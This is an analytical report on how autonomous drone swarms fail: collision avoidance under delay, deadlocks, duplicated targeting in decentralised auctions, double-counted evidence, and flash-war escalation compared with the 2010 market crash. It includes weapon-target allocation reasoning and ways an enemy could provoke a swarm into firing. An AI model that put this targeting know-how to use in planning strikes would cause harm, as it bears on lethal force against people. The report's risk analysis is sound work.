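Basic ORCA also assumes that a drone can change velocity instantly. Real aircraft need time to turn, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air. *Stability of Spatially Distributed, Intersecting Aircraft Flows Under Sequential Conflict Resolution Schemes* (2010) relates a sideways shift *d* over a forward distance *D* to a heading change of arctan(*d*/*D*). Moving 10 metres aside takes a turn of about 6 degrees if the conflict is 100 metres ahead, but about 27 degrees if it is 20 metres ahead. An aircraft with a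 wide turning circle has to start turning much earlier than the cone alone suggests.

In a dense crowd, the limits on a drone's velocity may rule out every option. The software then has to pick the velocity that breaks the limits least, and separation is no longer guaranteed, even if every drone has perfect data and cooperates fully.

### An avoidance move that creates the next conflict

Air traffic researchers call it a domino effect when one aircraft's swerve forces another to swerve, and so on. Taylor, Luzzi and Nowzari, whose experiments are described below, give an example with only three units, in which dodging one neighbour pushes a unit faster into the other.

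To measure the effect, researchers simulate the same traffic twice, once with avoidance switched off and once with it on. They count conflicts, meaning predicted breaches of the minimum separation, and calculate

*domino effect* = *C*(on) / *C*(off) − 1

If the traffic has 200 conflicts without avoidance and 260 with it, the result is 0.3, meaning the manoeuvres created 30 per cent more conflicts than flying straight on would have. The aircraft may resolve most of the 260, so more conflicts need not mean more collisions. But each extra manoeuvre takes up space and time, which are scarce in a crowd. The 2010 study of intersecting flows therefore used an endless stream of aircraft, so that a chain reaction that would fade out in a short simulation had time to develop.

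Some chains of manoeuvres return the aircraft to the arrangement they started in, and the cycle repeats forever unless something outside disturbs it. *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) calls this a livelock. The study compared a planner that solved the whole traffic pattern in advance, aircraft that collaborated, and aircraft that each followed avoidance rules without consulting the others. Only the last group, which most resembles a swarm under radio silence, produced livelocks, and it also flew the most wasteful routes. The likelihood of a livelock hardly changed between three and four aircraft, but that is too narrow a range to draw conclusions about swarms of a hundred.

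### Deadlock, and patterns that avoidance destroys

If four drones reach a crossing together and each gives way to the others, none of them moves. This deadlock involves no collision, so a test that counts only crashes will score it as a success.

Taylor, Luzzi and Nowzari (2019), in *On the Effects of Collision Avoidance on Emergent Swarm Behavior*, showed how avoidance can keep a swarm from doing its task. They simulated 12 units meant to circle a common point. Each unit kept a steady speed and steered towards where the others had been 2.5 seconds earlier. When the units could pass through one another, they formed a neat ring. The team then gave the units solid bodies, limited their acceleration and replaced any that crashed with a new one at a safe distance.

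With the repulsion setting at 0.15, the units crashed too often to form a ring. At 0.3 they avoided one another and formed the ring. At 4 they scattered aimlessly. The engineer had to find the right setting, which depended on everything else about the swarm.

In follow-up work, Taylor and colleagues compared four avoidance methods with 20 units. They tested each method with 62,500 combinations of unit size, sensing radius and caution, running each combination from 50 different starts. ORCA and a method based on barrier functions consistently did better than the two simpler methods. But with every method, the ring got worse as the units got bigger, however well the method was tuned. With very large units, the barrier method left most of them deadlocked in a clump, while ORCA kept them moving in an unplanned flock.

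The team advises designing the swarm's behaviour and its collision avoidance together rather than adding one to the other afterwards. A ring is a demanding test because units must pass close to each other in opposite directions. Tasks that already spread units out, such as searching an area, conflict much less with avoidance.

*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) reports simulations in which drones claimed places in a formation. A safety filter restricted each drone's next move to a cell of space it could safely occupy. In one experiment, all 720 runs without the filter ended with collisions, while none did with it. Across all the study's experiments, drones overlapped in 5 of 21,088 runs, never by more than 1 per cent of a drone's diameter.

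In four of those five runs, swarms of 150 or 300 drones jammed. The filter found no safe cell and fell back on the least bad move, thousands of times in a single run. An auction-like method of assigning places caused such jams more often, because drones competing for the same place waited together near it. The fifth run had only 34 drones but four times the usual position noise. The study leaves open how to build a filter that stays safe in jams. Simulated overlaps this shallow would probably be harmless on their own, but two real drones that close would already be in each other's downwash.

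Settings that reduce crowding can sometimes increase collisions. *Short-Term Guidance Algorithm on a Drone Road System* (2025) simulated drones in lanes joined by ramps. In heavy traffic, drones built up in front of the ramps, partly because the software rated the inner lanes, which have the most neighbours, as the riskiest and gave them the lowest priority. A different setting eased the crowding, but only the setting that caused it brought the collision rate close to zero.

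### Old position data

Two drones flying towards each other at 20 metres per second close at 40 metres per second. If 0.25 seconds pass between measuring a position and acting on it, they are 10 metres closer by the time they react. In the ORCA example, the gap would have shrunk from 100 to 90 metres, so a correction calculated for 100 metres would make the drones pass 9 metres apart instead of 10.

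The distance lost to the delay matters more because the drones also need room to brake. A drone that slows at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so two drones approaching head-on need 80 metres. If they detect each other at 85 metres and react instantly, they stop 5 metres apart. The delay increases the distance they need to 90 metres, so they collide.

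A drone can compensate by assuming that its neighbour has continued in a straight line since the last report. This fails when the neighbour turns, as it does during an avoidance manoeuvre. Reports can also be much older than a quarter of a second. In the Bordeaux flights of Verdoucq and colleagues, drones sent telemetry once a second. At that rate, two drones closing at 40 metres per second could come 40 metres nearer between reports.

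Delay also causes oscillation. A drone keeps moving away from a neighbour that has already left, so it overshoots and meets the neighbour on its other side. According to Vásárhelyi and colleagues, flocking models that are stable under ideal conditions tend to oscillate under real delays, errors and limits on acceleration.

#### Thirty drones in 2018

Their own experiment was an early demonstration that careful tuning can control these effects. The main idea was to limit how fast a drone may approach a neighbour, based on the distance left for braking. At high speeds the limit is roughly √(2*ar*), where *a* is the preferred braking rate and *r* is the remaining distance. If *a* is 4 metres per second squared, a drone may approach at 20 metres per second when 50 metres remain, but only at about 9 metres per second when 10 metres remain.

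The model had 11 settings, too many to adjust by hand, so the team used an evolutionary algorithm to search for good values in simulations of 100 drones with a one-second communication delay and realistic noise. Each search ran 15,000 simulated ten-minute flights and took two to six days on a supercomputer. The resulting settings produced a gentle repulsion that began at long range, rather than the strong short-range push the team had expected.

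When the team repeated the tuned simulation 100 times at each speed, the simulated drones occasionally collided. The algorithm had scored collisions on a sliding scale, so it selected settings that allowed a few but kept the flock tighter. Before flying real drones, the team strengthened the repulsion by hand.

Thirty quadcopters then flew at one altitude in a virtual square 200 to 260 metres wide, at 4, 6 and 8 metres per second. They had no leader or central controller, and they didn't collide with each other or with virtual obstacles. The average distance to the nearest neighbour ranged from 12 to 30 metres, and the smallest gap at any moment was between about 5 and 15 metres. The published results come from selected stable flights of 10 to 15 minutes, so they show that such flights are possible but not how often attempts fail.

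The method worked less well at high speed. In simulations at 32 metres per second, even the tuned flock averaged 3.5 collisions per run. The collisions disappeared when the team cut the delay to less than a second, provided the drones could receive each other's signals from more than about 240 metres away. Jamming could deprive a fast military swarm of both the short delay and the long range at once.

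### Recent flights with real drones

Newer flights with small groups have also gone well. *SwarmNxt* (2026) describes six drones that repeatedly flew to random points on a circle 5.6 metres across, so that their paths kept crossing near the middle, where their rotors disturbed each other's air. They flew for about two hours in total without a collision, despite radio delays and the loss of 0.2 per cent of messages. But if collisions happen at random, two hours without one is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as 1.5 an hour. Jamming would also block far more than 0.2 per cent of messages.

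In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), eight drones flew outdoors without any collisions, despite gusts and satellite-positioning errors. According to the paper, a swarm can't simply use the collision alarms of ordinary aviation, because they depend on the separation between aircraft and drones in close formation would set them off constantly.

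### Crowding without contact

A tight group is vulnerable even if its members never touch, because one blast, jammer or net can affect many of them. For a flat formation on a square grid, the average number of drones inside a circle of radius *R* is about π*R*²/*s*², where *s* is the spacing. A blast that disables everything within 15 metres would therefore disable, on average, fewer than one drone at a spacing of 30 metres, about five at 12 metres and about 28 at 5 metres. Average spacings in the 2018 flights ranged from 12 to 30 metres.

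This is a geometric argument, not a record of what weapons have done to swarms, and it leaves out debris and drones that shield each other. But it implies that crowding makes drones more vulnerable to attack even before any collide, because drones waiting in a jam or converging on one objective form a compact target.

Spacing protects a swarm less against a jammer than against a blast, because a jammer may cover kilometres. Spreading out also lengthens the radio links between neighbours, which makes the swarm easier to jam and brings it closer to the range at which it breaks apart.

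## Why do several units end up doing the same job?

Units duplicate work when they choose tasks without knowing what the others have chosen. The simplest case is a swarm that doesn't communicate. If 100 drones each pick one of 100 targets at random, the chance that nobody picks a given target is (99/100)¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. So about 37 targets get no drone, another 37 get exactly one, and the other 26 share the remaining 63 drones. That makes about 37 of the 100 drones surplus.

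Picking the nearest target can turn out worse, though it sounds more sensible. Drones launched from the same lorry will mostly have the same nearest target, so all 100 may fly to it. If the drones start spread out along a line, all those near a target that sticks out towards them will pick it, and none will pick the targets behind it.

### When several weapons should share a target

Sending several munitions to one target is often deliberate, because any one of them may miss. Working out how many to send where is the weapon-target assignment problem, which the economist Alan Manne described in 1958. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) gives a version for several types of weapon. With only one type, the expected value of the targets that survive is

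*S* = Σ *a*ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*x*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is the value of target *i*, *p*ᵢ the chance that one weapon destroys it and *x*ᵢ the number of weapons sent. The planner chooses the numbers *x*ᵢ that make *S* as small as possible with the weapons available.

Suppose a radar is worth 10 points and a lorry 3, and each drone has a 60 per cent chance of destroying whatever it attacks. The first drone sent to the radar gains 6 points on average. A second gains 2.4, because it matters only in the 40 per cent of cases where the first fails. A drone sent to the lorry gains 1.8. With two drones, both should attack the radar. A third should attack the lorry, because at the radar it would gain only 0.96, about half as much. Sending it to the radar anyway would be duplication.

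The formula holds only if the drones succeed or fail independently. If the "radar" is a decoy, or if all the drones have the same wrong coordinates, the second drone adds nothing. It may also be better to attack in sequence. If the second drone waits to see whether the first succeeds, the pair still has an 84 per cent chance of destroying the radar, but uses 1.4 drones on average instead of 2. This requires something to observe the first result and report it to the second drone in time.

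Even ten drones and ten targets allow ten billion assignments. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) notes that Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved this assignment problem NP-complete in 1986, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. In practice, though, computers do much better. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen and Xu, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Bertsimas and Paskov on solving large cases in seconds. But such methods need one computer that holds all the data, which a leaderless swarm doesn't have.

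### How an auction divides the work

The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) is the standard auction for giving each drone in a leaderless swarm a list of tasks. Choi, Brunet and How (2009) presented it in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, along with a simpler version in which each drone takes one task at a time. A drone's bid is its estimate of the value it would add by doing the task, and the highest bid wins.

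Each drone keeps a table of the highest bid it knows of for each target and which drone made it. It repeats two steps. First, it builds a list of tasks, called its bundle, by adding whichever target it would gain the most from, as long as its bid beats the one in the table. Then it exchanges tables with the drones in radio range and keeps the higher bid for each target. A fixed rule, such as favouring the lower serial number, settles ties. Time stamps stop outdated bids relayed by a third drone from overwriting newer ones.

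Suppose drone A bids 8 for a fuel depot and then 6 for a bridge that it would reach after the depot. Drone B bids 9 for the depot and 5 for the bridge. When they exchange tables, A loses the depot to B's higher bid. A also withdraws its bid for the bridge, because the 6 assumed a route by way of the depot. Flying straight to the bridge would get it there sooner, so it now bids 7. B has already given up the bridge because A's earlier bid of 6 beat its 5. After one more exchange, both tables show B with the depot and A with the bridge.

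Choi and colleagues proved that this process ends with no target assigned to two drones, and that the resulting plan has at least half the total value of the best possible one. If the network is fixed and all the drones exchange messages in step, the number of rounds is at most the number of tasks multiplied by the number of radio hops across the network. Ten tasks and three hops would therefore take at most 30 rounds.

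#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires diminishing gains, which means that adding one task to a drone's list never makes another task worth more to it. Many military tasks don't meet this condition. If a river has two bridges, destroying one achieves little unless the other is destroyed too, so the second bridge becomes more valuable once the first is on the list. Bids can then rise as lists change, and the auction may never settle. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) uses the algorithm to share out observations among satellites. Its scores don't meet the condition either, so it adjusts the bids before the satellites exchange them.

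The links between the drones must also connect the whole group over some limited period, so that every winning bid eventually reaches every drone. The drones don't all need to be in contact at the same time.

A less obvious condition is that all the drones list the same targets. If one drone places a lorry 30 metres east of where another places it, their tables may contain two lorries. The auction then correctly assigns one drone to each entry, and both drones attack the same vehicle.

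Exchanging messages takes time even when all these conditions hold. Thirty rounds take 1.2 seconds if each message takes 0.04 seconds, but half a minute if the drones exchange tables once a second. At 20 metres per second, a drone flies 600 metres in those 30 seconds, perhaps towards a target it is about to lose.

### Splitting the network in two

Now suppose a hill or a jammer divides eight drones into a western group and an eastern group, and both groups see a new target between them. Drone A wins the western auction with a bid of 8, and drone E wins the eastern auction with a bid of 9. Each group runs its auction correctly and assigns one drone to the target, so two drones set off. Neither group can detect the duplication, because all the tables within each group agree.

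A split can also duplicate work that the drones had already divided up. If the western group assumes that the silent eastern drones have crashed, it will reassign their targets, even though those drones may still be on their way. If it assumes that they are still flying, the targets of any drone that has crashed will go unattacked. Designers therefore need to decide how long a group should wait before reassigning a silent drone's targets.

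When the groups regain contact, they compare tables. E's bid of 9 beats A's 8, so A gives up the target and has wasted the flight so far. If the software compares only the original bids, A may have to turn back just short of the target while E is still kilometres away. Recalculating the bids in flight avoids this, but the target may then be reassigned repeatedly as the drones move and links drop and return. If both munitions strike before contact returns, the comparison comes too late to prevent the duplication.

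In *CC-OPI*, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured these effects in simulations of rescue drones that had to deliver supplies before deadlines. The table gives their averages over 30 scenarios, each with ten drones and 30 tasks. Wasted flight is the distance a drone flew towards a task before losing it to another drone.

| Method and radio range | Tasks completed on time | Wasted flight, out of total |
|---|---|---|
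| CBBA, every drone in contact | 82% | none, planned before take-off |
| CBBA, 250 metres, planned before take-off | 59% | none, planned before take-off |
| CBBA, 250 metres, replanning in flight | 71% | 55 of 97 km |
| Fixed territories, 250 metres | 72% | 77 of 119 km |
| Liu and Zhang's method, 250 metres | 79% | 45 of 105 km |

In the second row, the drones typically had no other drone within range when they made their plans, so each planned alone. Replanning in flight recovered about half of the lost performance, but the drones wasted more than half of the distance they flew. There was also a median of 660 task transfers per run, against 19 for Liu and Zhang's method. Part of that difference comes from how transfers are counted, since a CBBA drone that loses one task also releases every task it added afterwards, and each release counts as a transfer.

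Liu and Zhang's method penalises distant tasks, so drones tend to stay near where they started even when they can't negotiate. In a set of runs with looser deadlines, drones without this penalty completed just as many tasks, but wasted flight rose by 26.5 per cent and transfers by 37.6 per cent. The method also stops other drones taking over a task once its owner is serving it or is within about 50 metres of it. This lock reduced wasted flight by 9 to 12 per cent in tests at different radio ranges. A separate rule lets drones leave their area for a neglected task whose deadline is close.

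These results probably understate how wasteful duplication is for munitions. A rescue drone that arrives to find the job done can fly on to the next one, while a munition that has begun its final dive may be unable to stop. The penalty for distance also depends on the drones starting far apart, and Liu and Zhang didn't test drones that start in a cluster, as they would after launch from a single vehicle.

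### Lost messages

Radio links lose some messages more often than they lose all of them. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared six ways of sharing out tasks among four simulated robots, which had to visit ten targets on a grid. The simulations used 500 layouts, with perfect radio and under 24 kinds of impairment. Robots made redundant visits, to targets another robot had already reached, when they missed the message that the target was done. With settings meant to minimise the team's total travel, the best method averaged 1.15 redundant visits per mission across the impaired conditions, and the worst averaged 3.4.

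In another test, the robots stood still and tried to agree on a complete plan before moving. A plan was valid only if every target appeared exactly once in the robots' combined routes. With perfect radio, an asynchronous version of CBBA, in which the robots don't have to exchange messages in step, produced a valid plan in all 100 trials, and the plan then held steady in 98. When the radio lost half of all messages, the algorithm produced a valid plan in 35 trials and a steady one in only 9, even though the robots had up to 500 rounds to agree. One likely reason is that the robots transmitted only changes to their tables, so a robot that missed a change might never receive it.

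Two methods succeeded in every trial with half the messages lost. In the first, each robot predicts its teammates' plans and uses messages to correct the predictions. In the second, each robot solves the whole assignment for itself. If all the robots start with the same data and run the same calculation, they reach the same answer without negotiating. The test gave every robot the correct position of every robot and target at the start. When the robots were moving and had to learn of each other's progress by radio, the second method averaged 1.7 redundant visits per mission when communications were impaired. It therefore avoids duplication only while the robots' data match, and in a fight the drones' data will differ almost at once.

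Lost messages do more harm when robots have longer task lists. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, varied the maximum length of a robot's list from one task to twelve, in 300 layouts. When the radio lost a quarter of all messages, total travel under the asynchronous CBBA rose by 20 per cent with one-task lists and by 65 per cent with twelve-task lists. A robot with a long list holds more claims that may be out of date. Of the lengths they tried, twelve gave the least total travel with perfect radio, but two gave the least when messages were lost. If an engineer chose twelve on a test range with good radio and kept it under jamming, total travel would be about 14 per cent higher, and the busiest robot would travel 30 per cent further.

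Sending everything more often would help with random losses, but it takes up radio time. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) notes that CBBA's messages can become a bottleneck in large groups or where bandwidth is scarce. Both studies by Lott and Honary simulated small groups, and neither varied the delay, so the effect of delay on duplication is much less certain than the effect of loss.

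### Counting the same evidence more than once

Drones can also duplicate evidence. Suppose that 1 per cent of the objects in an area are hostile, so the odds that a given object is hostile are 1 to 99. A drone's camera produces a report that is ten times as likely for a hostile object as for a harmless one. The report multiplies the odds by 10, which makes them 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent. Three such independent reports would multiply the odds by 1,000 and raise the probability to about 91 per cent.

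Now suppose only drone A has seen the object. It sends its report to B and C, which update their estimates and pass them to D. D also receives A's report directly. If D treats the three messages as independent, its estimate reaches 91 per cent from a single observation. If D then broadcasts that estimate, A may also become more confident because of its own original report.

Good radio links prevent duplicated tasks, but they can also make a drone more likely to count the same report more than once, because each report has more routes to it. Auctions don't have this problem, because a drone that hears a highest bid of 9 three times still records 9. When a drone combines reports as evidence, each repeat changes the result unless the software recognises it as a repeat.

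#### Covariance intersection

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published one remedy in 1997. Covariance intersection combines two estimates safely even if nobody knows how much evidence they share. For a position along a line, with estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂ and error variances *V*₁ and *V*₂, the combined variance *V* and estimate *x* are

1/*V* = *w*/*V*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*V*₂

*x* = *V* (*w* *x*₁/*V*₁ + (1 − *w*) *x*₂/*V*₂)

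The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually picks the value that minimises the remaining uncertainty. The standard formula for independent estimates adds 1/*V*₁ and 1/*V*₂ without weights.

If two drones each report a vehicle's position with a typical error of 10 metres, the usual formula gives a combined error of 7.1 metres. That figure is right if the drones measured separately, but wrong if one was repeating the other's report. Covariance intersection keeps the error at 10 metres in both cases.

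Covariance intersection can still produce a better overall estimate when the individual estimates have different strengths. Suppose a drone south of the vehicle knows its east–west position to within 5 metres but its north–south position only to within 20, and a drone to the east has the opposite errors. Covariance intersection gives about 6.9 metres in both directions. If the two measurements really were independent, the usual formula would correctly give 4.9 metres, so the cautious method would be less precise than it could be.

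The drawback can be much more serious when the drones are judging whether an object is hostile. The equivalent rule averages their log-odds instead of adding up the evidence. If three drones each put the probability at 9 per cent, their joint estimate is also 9 per cent. This is correct if they are repeating one report, but if they made three independent observations, the right answer is 91 per cent and the swarm will dismiss a likely threat. The method also assumes that each drone reports its own error accurately, and it can't correct for a satellite-navigation signal that an enemy has falsified for all of them.

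#### Tracking the source

The alternative is to label each observation with the time and the drone that made it. A drone that receives the same observation by three routes then counts it once, but still adds up separate observations. This loses no information as long as the drones pass on the original observations. But 100 drones that each make one observation a second produce 60,000 in ten minutes, which is a lot to send over a jammed network.

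To save bandwidth, drones can send summaries with a list of the observations behind them. A drone may then receive one summary that combines observations from drones A and B, and another that combines observations from B and C. It can't subtract the overlap unless it also has B's contribution separately. Without that, it must either discard one summary, losing the evidence from A or C, or use covariance intersection, which gives a more cautious result.

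Labels also can't reveal a shared cause of error. If three drones run the same faulty recognition software, the labels still show three separate observations.

### The cost in a fight

If a swarm carries only as many munitions as there are targets, each extra munition sent to one target leaves another without any. Redundant visits make Lott and Honary's robots travel somewhat farther, but a munition can't go back to the target it should have attacked. The missed target may also go unnoticed for a while, because when the network splits, both groups' tables can show every target as assigned.

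Duplication can also do harm by putting excess force on the target. Suppose a commander approves a strike near houses expecting one warhead, but three drones arrive, each with a 60 per cent chance of hitting. If none of them can break off, the chance of two or more hits is about 65 per cent. The approval may have depended on a damage estimate that no longer applies.

Double-counted evidence can make such a strike seem better justified than it is. If drones request permission to fire at 90 per cent confidence, an object that one camera reported once now meets the threshold, and the operator sees several drones that appear to confirm each other. Checking with another drone won't help if it has only received the same report. The operator needs to know how many separate observations the confidence figure is based on, and whether the same software interpreted them all. Without that information,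 false agreement can also set off a chain of fire among drones that act on each other's alarms.

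## How could local rules escalate a fight?

Suppose a drone mistakes a farm lorry for a missile launcher and fires at it. The fight could then escalate in three ways. Other drones in the same swarm may attack because their neighbour did. An opposing swarm may respond to the shot, or to the manoeuvre before it, in a way that provokes another response. Or people on the other side may see the swarm, misjudge its purpose and order an attack.

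A person who has to approve every shot can interrupt a chain reaction between machines, but approval helps much less when the people giving it have misread the situation.

### Spread inside one swarm

Several drones are more likely to overcome a defended target if they attack together, so designers might include a local rule that tells a drone to prioritise any object a neighbour is attacking, and similar objects nearby. If the neighbour was wrong, the rule spreads its mistake. Each drone that joins in can then make the target look better confirmed, because the swarm counts the same evidence again.

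A branching process, the kind of model that scientists use for epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, gives a rough idea of how far the mistake could spread. Suppose each engagement triggers *R* others on average. The first mistaken shot triggers *R* more, those trigger *R*² between them, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

If *R* is above 1, the sum has no limit and the chain can keep growing. The chances in this table are invented for illustration, not measured from any swarm.

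| Neighbours per drone | Chance that each neighbour reacts | *R* | Expected total engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 24% | 0.96 | 25 |
| 6 | 20% | 1.2 | no limit |

When *R* is close to 1, small changes have large effects. Raising the chance of a reaction from 20 to 24 per cent multiplies the expected total by five. Crowding can have an even larger effect, because drones that bunch up over a target have more neighbours within range, and this can push *R* past 1 without any change to the software.

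Chains also vary widely around these averages. When *R* is 0.8, about 41 per cent of mistaken shots trigger nothing, while roughly one in 20 leads to 20 or more engagements. Even when *R* is 1.2, about 63 per cent of chains die out by themselves. If testers staged five mistaken shots with such a swarm, there would be a 10 per cent chance of all five chains dying out.

#### What the model leaves out

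Ammunition is the most obvious omission. A swarm of 100 single-use munitions can't make more than 100 attacks, whatever the value of *R*. A munition that has struck can't be triggered again, so every drone after the first can set off at most three of its four neighbours. If each neighbour has a 20 per cent chance of reacting, this reduces the expected total from 5 attacks to at most 3. Some neighbours will also be out of range of any target, and hold-fire rules may forbid others to attack.

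People can also stop the chain if they reject enough of the mistaken requests. Suppose *R* is 1.2 and an operator has to approve every shot. If the operator rejects half of the mistaken requests, *R* falls to 0.6 and the expected total is 2.5. If the operator rejects only one in ten, *R* is still 1.08 and the chain can still grow without limit.

The model also assumes that drones fire only because a neighbour did. If they all have the same faulty recognition software, many may independently attack harmless lorries. From a distance this would look like a chain reaction, but cutting the radio links between the drones wouldn't stop it.

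### Feedback between two swarms

Two swarms can provoke each other even if both have purely defensive rules. Suppose they patrol opposite sides of a border, and each is programmed to keep 10 per cent more drones at the border than the other. If they take turns to respond, with one response every five seconds, 10 drones become 20 in about 36 seconds and 100 in about two minutes. Neither program contains an instruction to build up forces, so engineers who tested either swarm alone would not see the problem.

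Whether the build-up continues depends on the product of the two swarms' ratios. If one swarm's rule is to keep 20 per cent more drones at the border than its opponent, and the opponent's rule is to keep 20 per cent fewer, the product is 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, and the numbers slowly fall. In this simple case, one side can stop the build-up by showing restraint, but it has to accept being outnumbered.

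*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) describes hypothetical scenarios in which such feedback leads to violence. In one, an American F-35 flies through disputed airspace with four autonomous escorts. A Chinese drone comes so close that one escort's software detects a threat to the pilot. The escort is too close to fire, so it rams the drone. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more uncrewed patrols. In another, an American drone classifies the radar of an automated Chinese air-defence system as hostile and shoots first. The clash destroys both machines, along with the records that might have explained what happened.

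These scenarios are invented, so they describe a possible mechanism but don't show how likely it is. Leys also gives two reasons testing and experience may not solve the problem. An adaptable enemy could easily beat a completely predictable weapon, so designers can't make their weapons too predictable. Each side also keeps replacing its systems, so lessons from an encounter between two old systems may not apply to new ones. Verbruggen warns that emergent swarms become even harder to predict when they meet each other.

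### Scharre's argument about speed and coupling

The fullest argument about escalation between fast autonomous weapons comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), he starts with the damage a failing weapon can do, which depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it keeps going before a person can stop it. If the weapon acts faster but the person doesn't, it does more damage before the person stops it.

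In the branching model, if *R* is 1.2 and each reaction takes two seconds, then 20 seconds after the first mistaken shot a large swarm will have made about 32 engagements on average. After 40 seconds it will have made about 225.

Scharre considers speed alongside the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal" accidents. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads directly to the next, with no slack for anyone to intervene. If the system is also complex, its parts will sometimes interact in ways that nobody foresaw. The resulting accidents are "normal" in the sense that they are rare but inevitable over a long enough time. Scharre uses one mistake in 10,000 encounters as an example rate. At that rate, a million encounters would produce 100 mistaken engagements, or 500 if each grew into a chain of five.

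Rival armed forces don't share their algorithms, so neither can test its weapons against the other's. An enemy may also learn how a weapon behaves and exploit it, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. If a swarm's drones join each other's attacks, an enemy might only need to provoke one drone into firing to set off the others.

Scharre's main safeguard is a person who authorises each engagement. This separates engagements, so one failure doesn't automatically cause many. However, competition encourages militaries to remove that person. In CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre describes quick reactions as a powerful advantage and reports that Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human decisions. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he asked whether the result could be a "flash war", in which machines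 escalate a conflict faster than people can control it. He took the phrase from the stock market.

### The market crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash and released their findings that September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010).

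They traced it to an investor that wanted to protect itself against falling share prices by selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor's algorithm had a simple rule to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing contracts back and forth, which the official report called a "hot potato" effect. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's figures for one 14-second period, in which these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. All these trades counted as volume, so the algorithm would sell faster under its 9 per cent rule even though few lasting buyers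 had appeared. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 4,500 in the next.

The E-mini's price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, according to passages that Mother Jones (2010) quotes from the report. By then the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices rebounded soon after.

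#### The dispute over the cause

The exchange rejected the emphasis on one seller. In a statement quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the orders were going through. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders also doubted the official account. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London-based trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market. Scharre quotes a CFTC official who said the trader's conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that contributed to the crash.

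*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by demanding immediate trades ahead of slower participants. The 2017 version adds that these traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. This may be the most useful finding for swarm designers, because it means that nobody could have found the danger by looking for a program that had malfunctioned.

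#### Where the analogy holds and fails

The crash shows that competing automated systems can feed back on each other faster than people can follow. Traders keep their algorithms secret from each other, much as armed forces do. If the prosecutors were right, an opponent can also exploit such systems.

But exchanges can halt trading. After the 2010 flash crash, they had to do so for any stock that moved 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). These halts give people time to look at what is happening, though they don't prevent every sudden fall. Scharre notes that more than 1,000 were triggered on one day in August 2015. He accepts that war has no authority that can call "time out", so each side has to build its own safeguards.

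The markets also recovered quickly. Low prices attract buyers, who push prices back up, but aircraft losses are permanent and don't give either side's software a reason to stop.

Small drones, however, are much slower than trading programs. A drone flying at 20 metres per second needs 50 seconds to cover a kilometre, and a munition strikes only once, while traders can keep reselling the same contract. A chain of drone attacks would therefore probably take minutes, giving people a chance to intervene if their radio links still work. They would have less time if the drones were already close together, or if the weapons were missiles or jammers.

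The analogy therefore makes the flash war mechanism credible but can't show how likely a flash war is. Because its cause is disputed, the crash is also weak evidence that one bad algorithm can start a runaway chain reaction by itself.

### When people misread a swarm

A swarm could also escalate a crisis without firing. Verbruggen argues that if a swarm's own operators struggle to understand what it is doing, an adversary will find it even harder. An unarmed swarm might stray into foreign airspace and look like an attack. The defenders probably couldn't tell whether the drones were carrying explosives or cameras. If they detected the swarm 6 kilometres away, approaching at 20 metres per second, they would have five minutes to decide how to respond.

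The swarm's owner may not be able to correct the impression in time. Units have to coordinate among themselves before they can carry out a new command, and a badly timed command can make things worse. In Verbruggen's example, repeated orders to regroup could scatter a swarm that has already begun to break up. Operators sometimes do better to wait, an idea researchers call "neglect benevolence". During a border incident, however, waiting could look like a decision to let the intrusion continue.

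People can also stop an escalation by recognising that a warning makes no sense. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that the United States wouldn't begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches. Scharre uses the case to show the value of human judgement.

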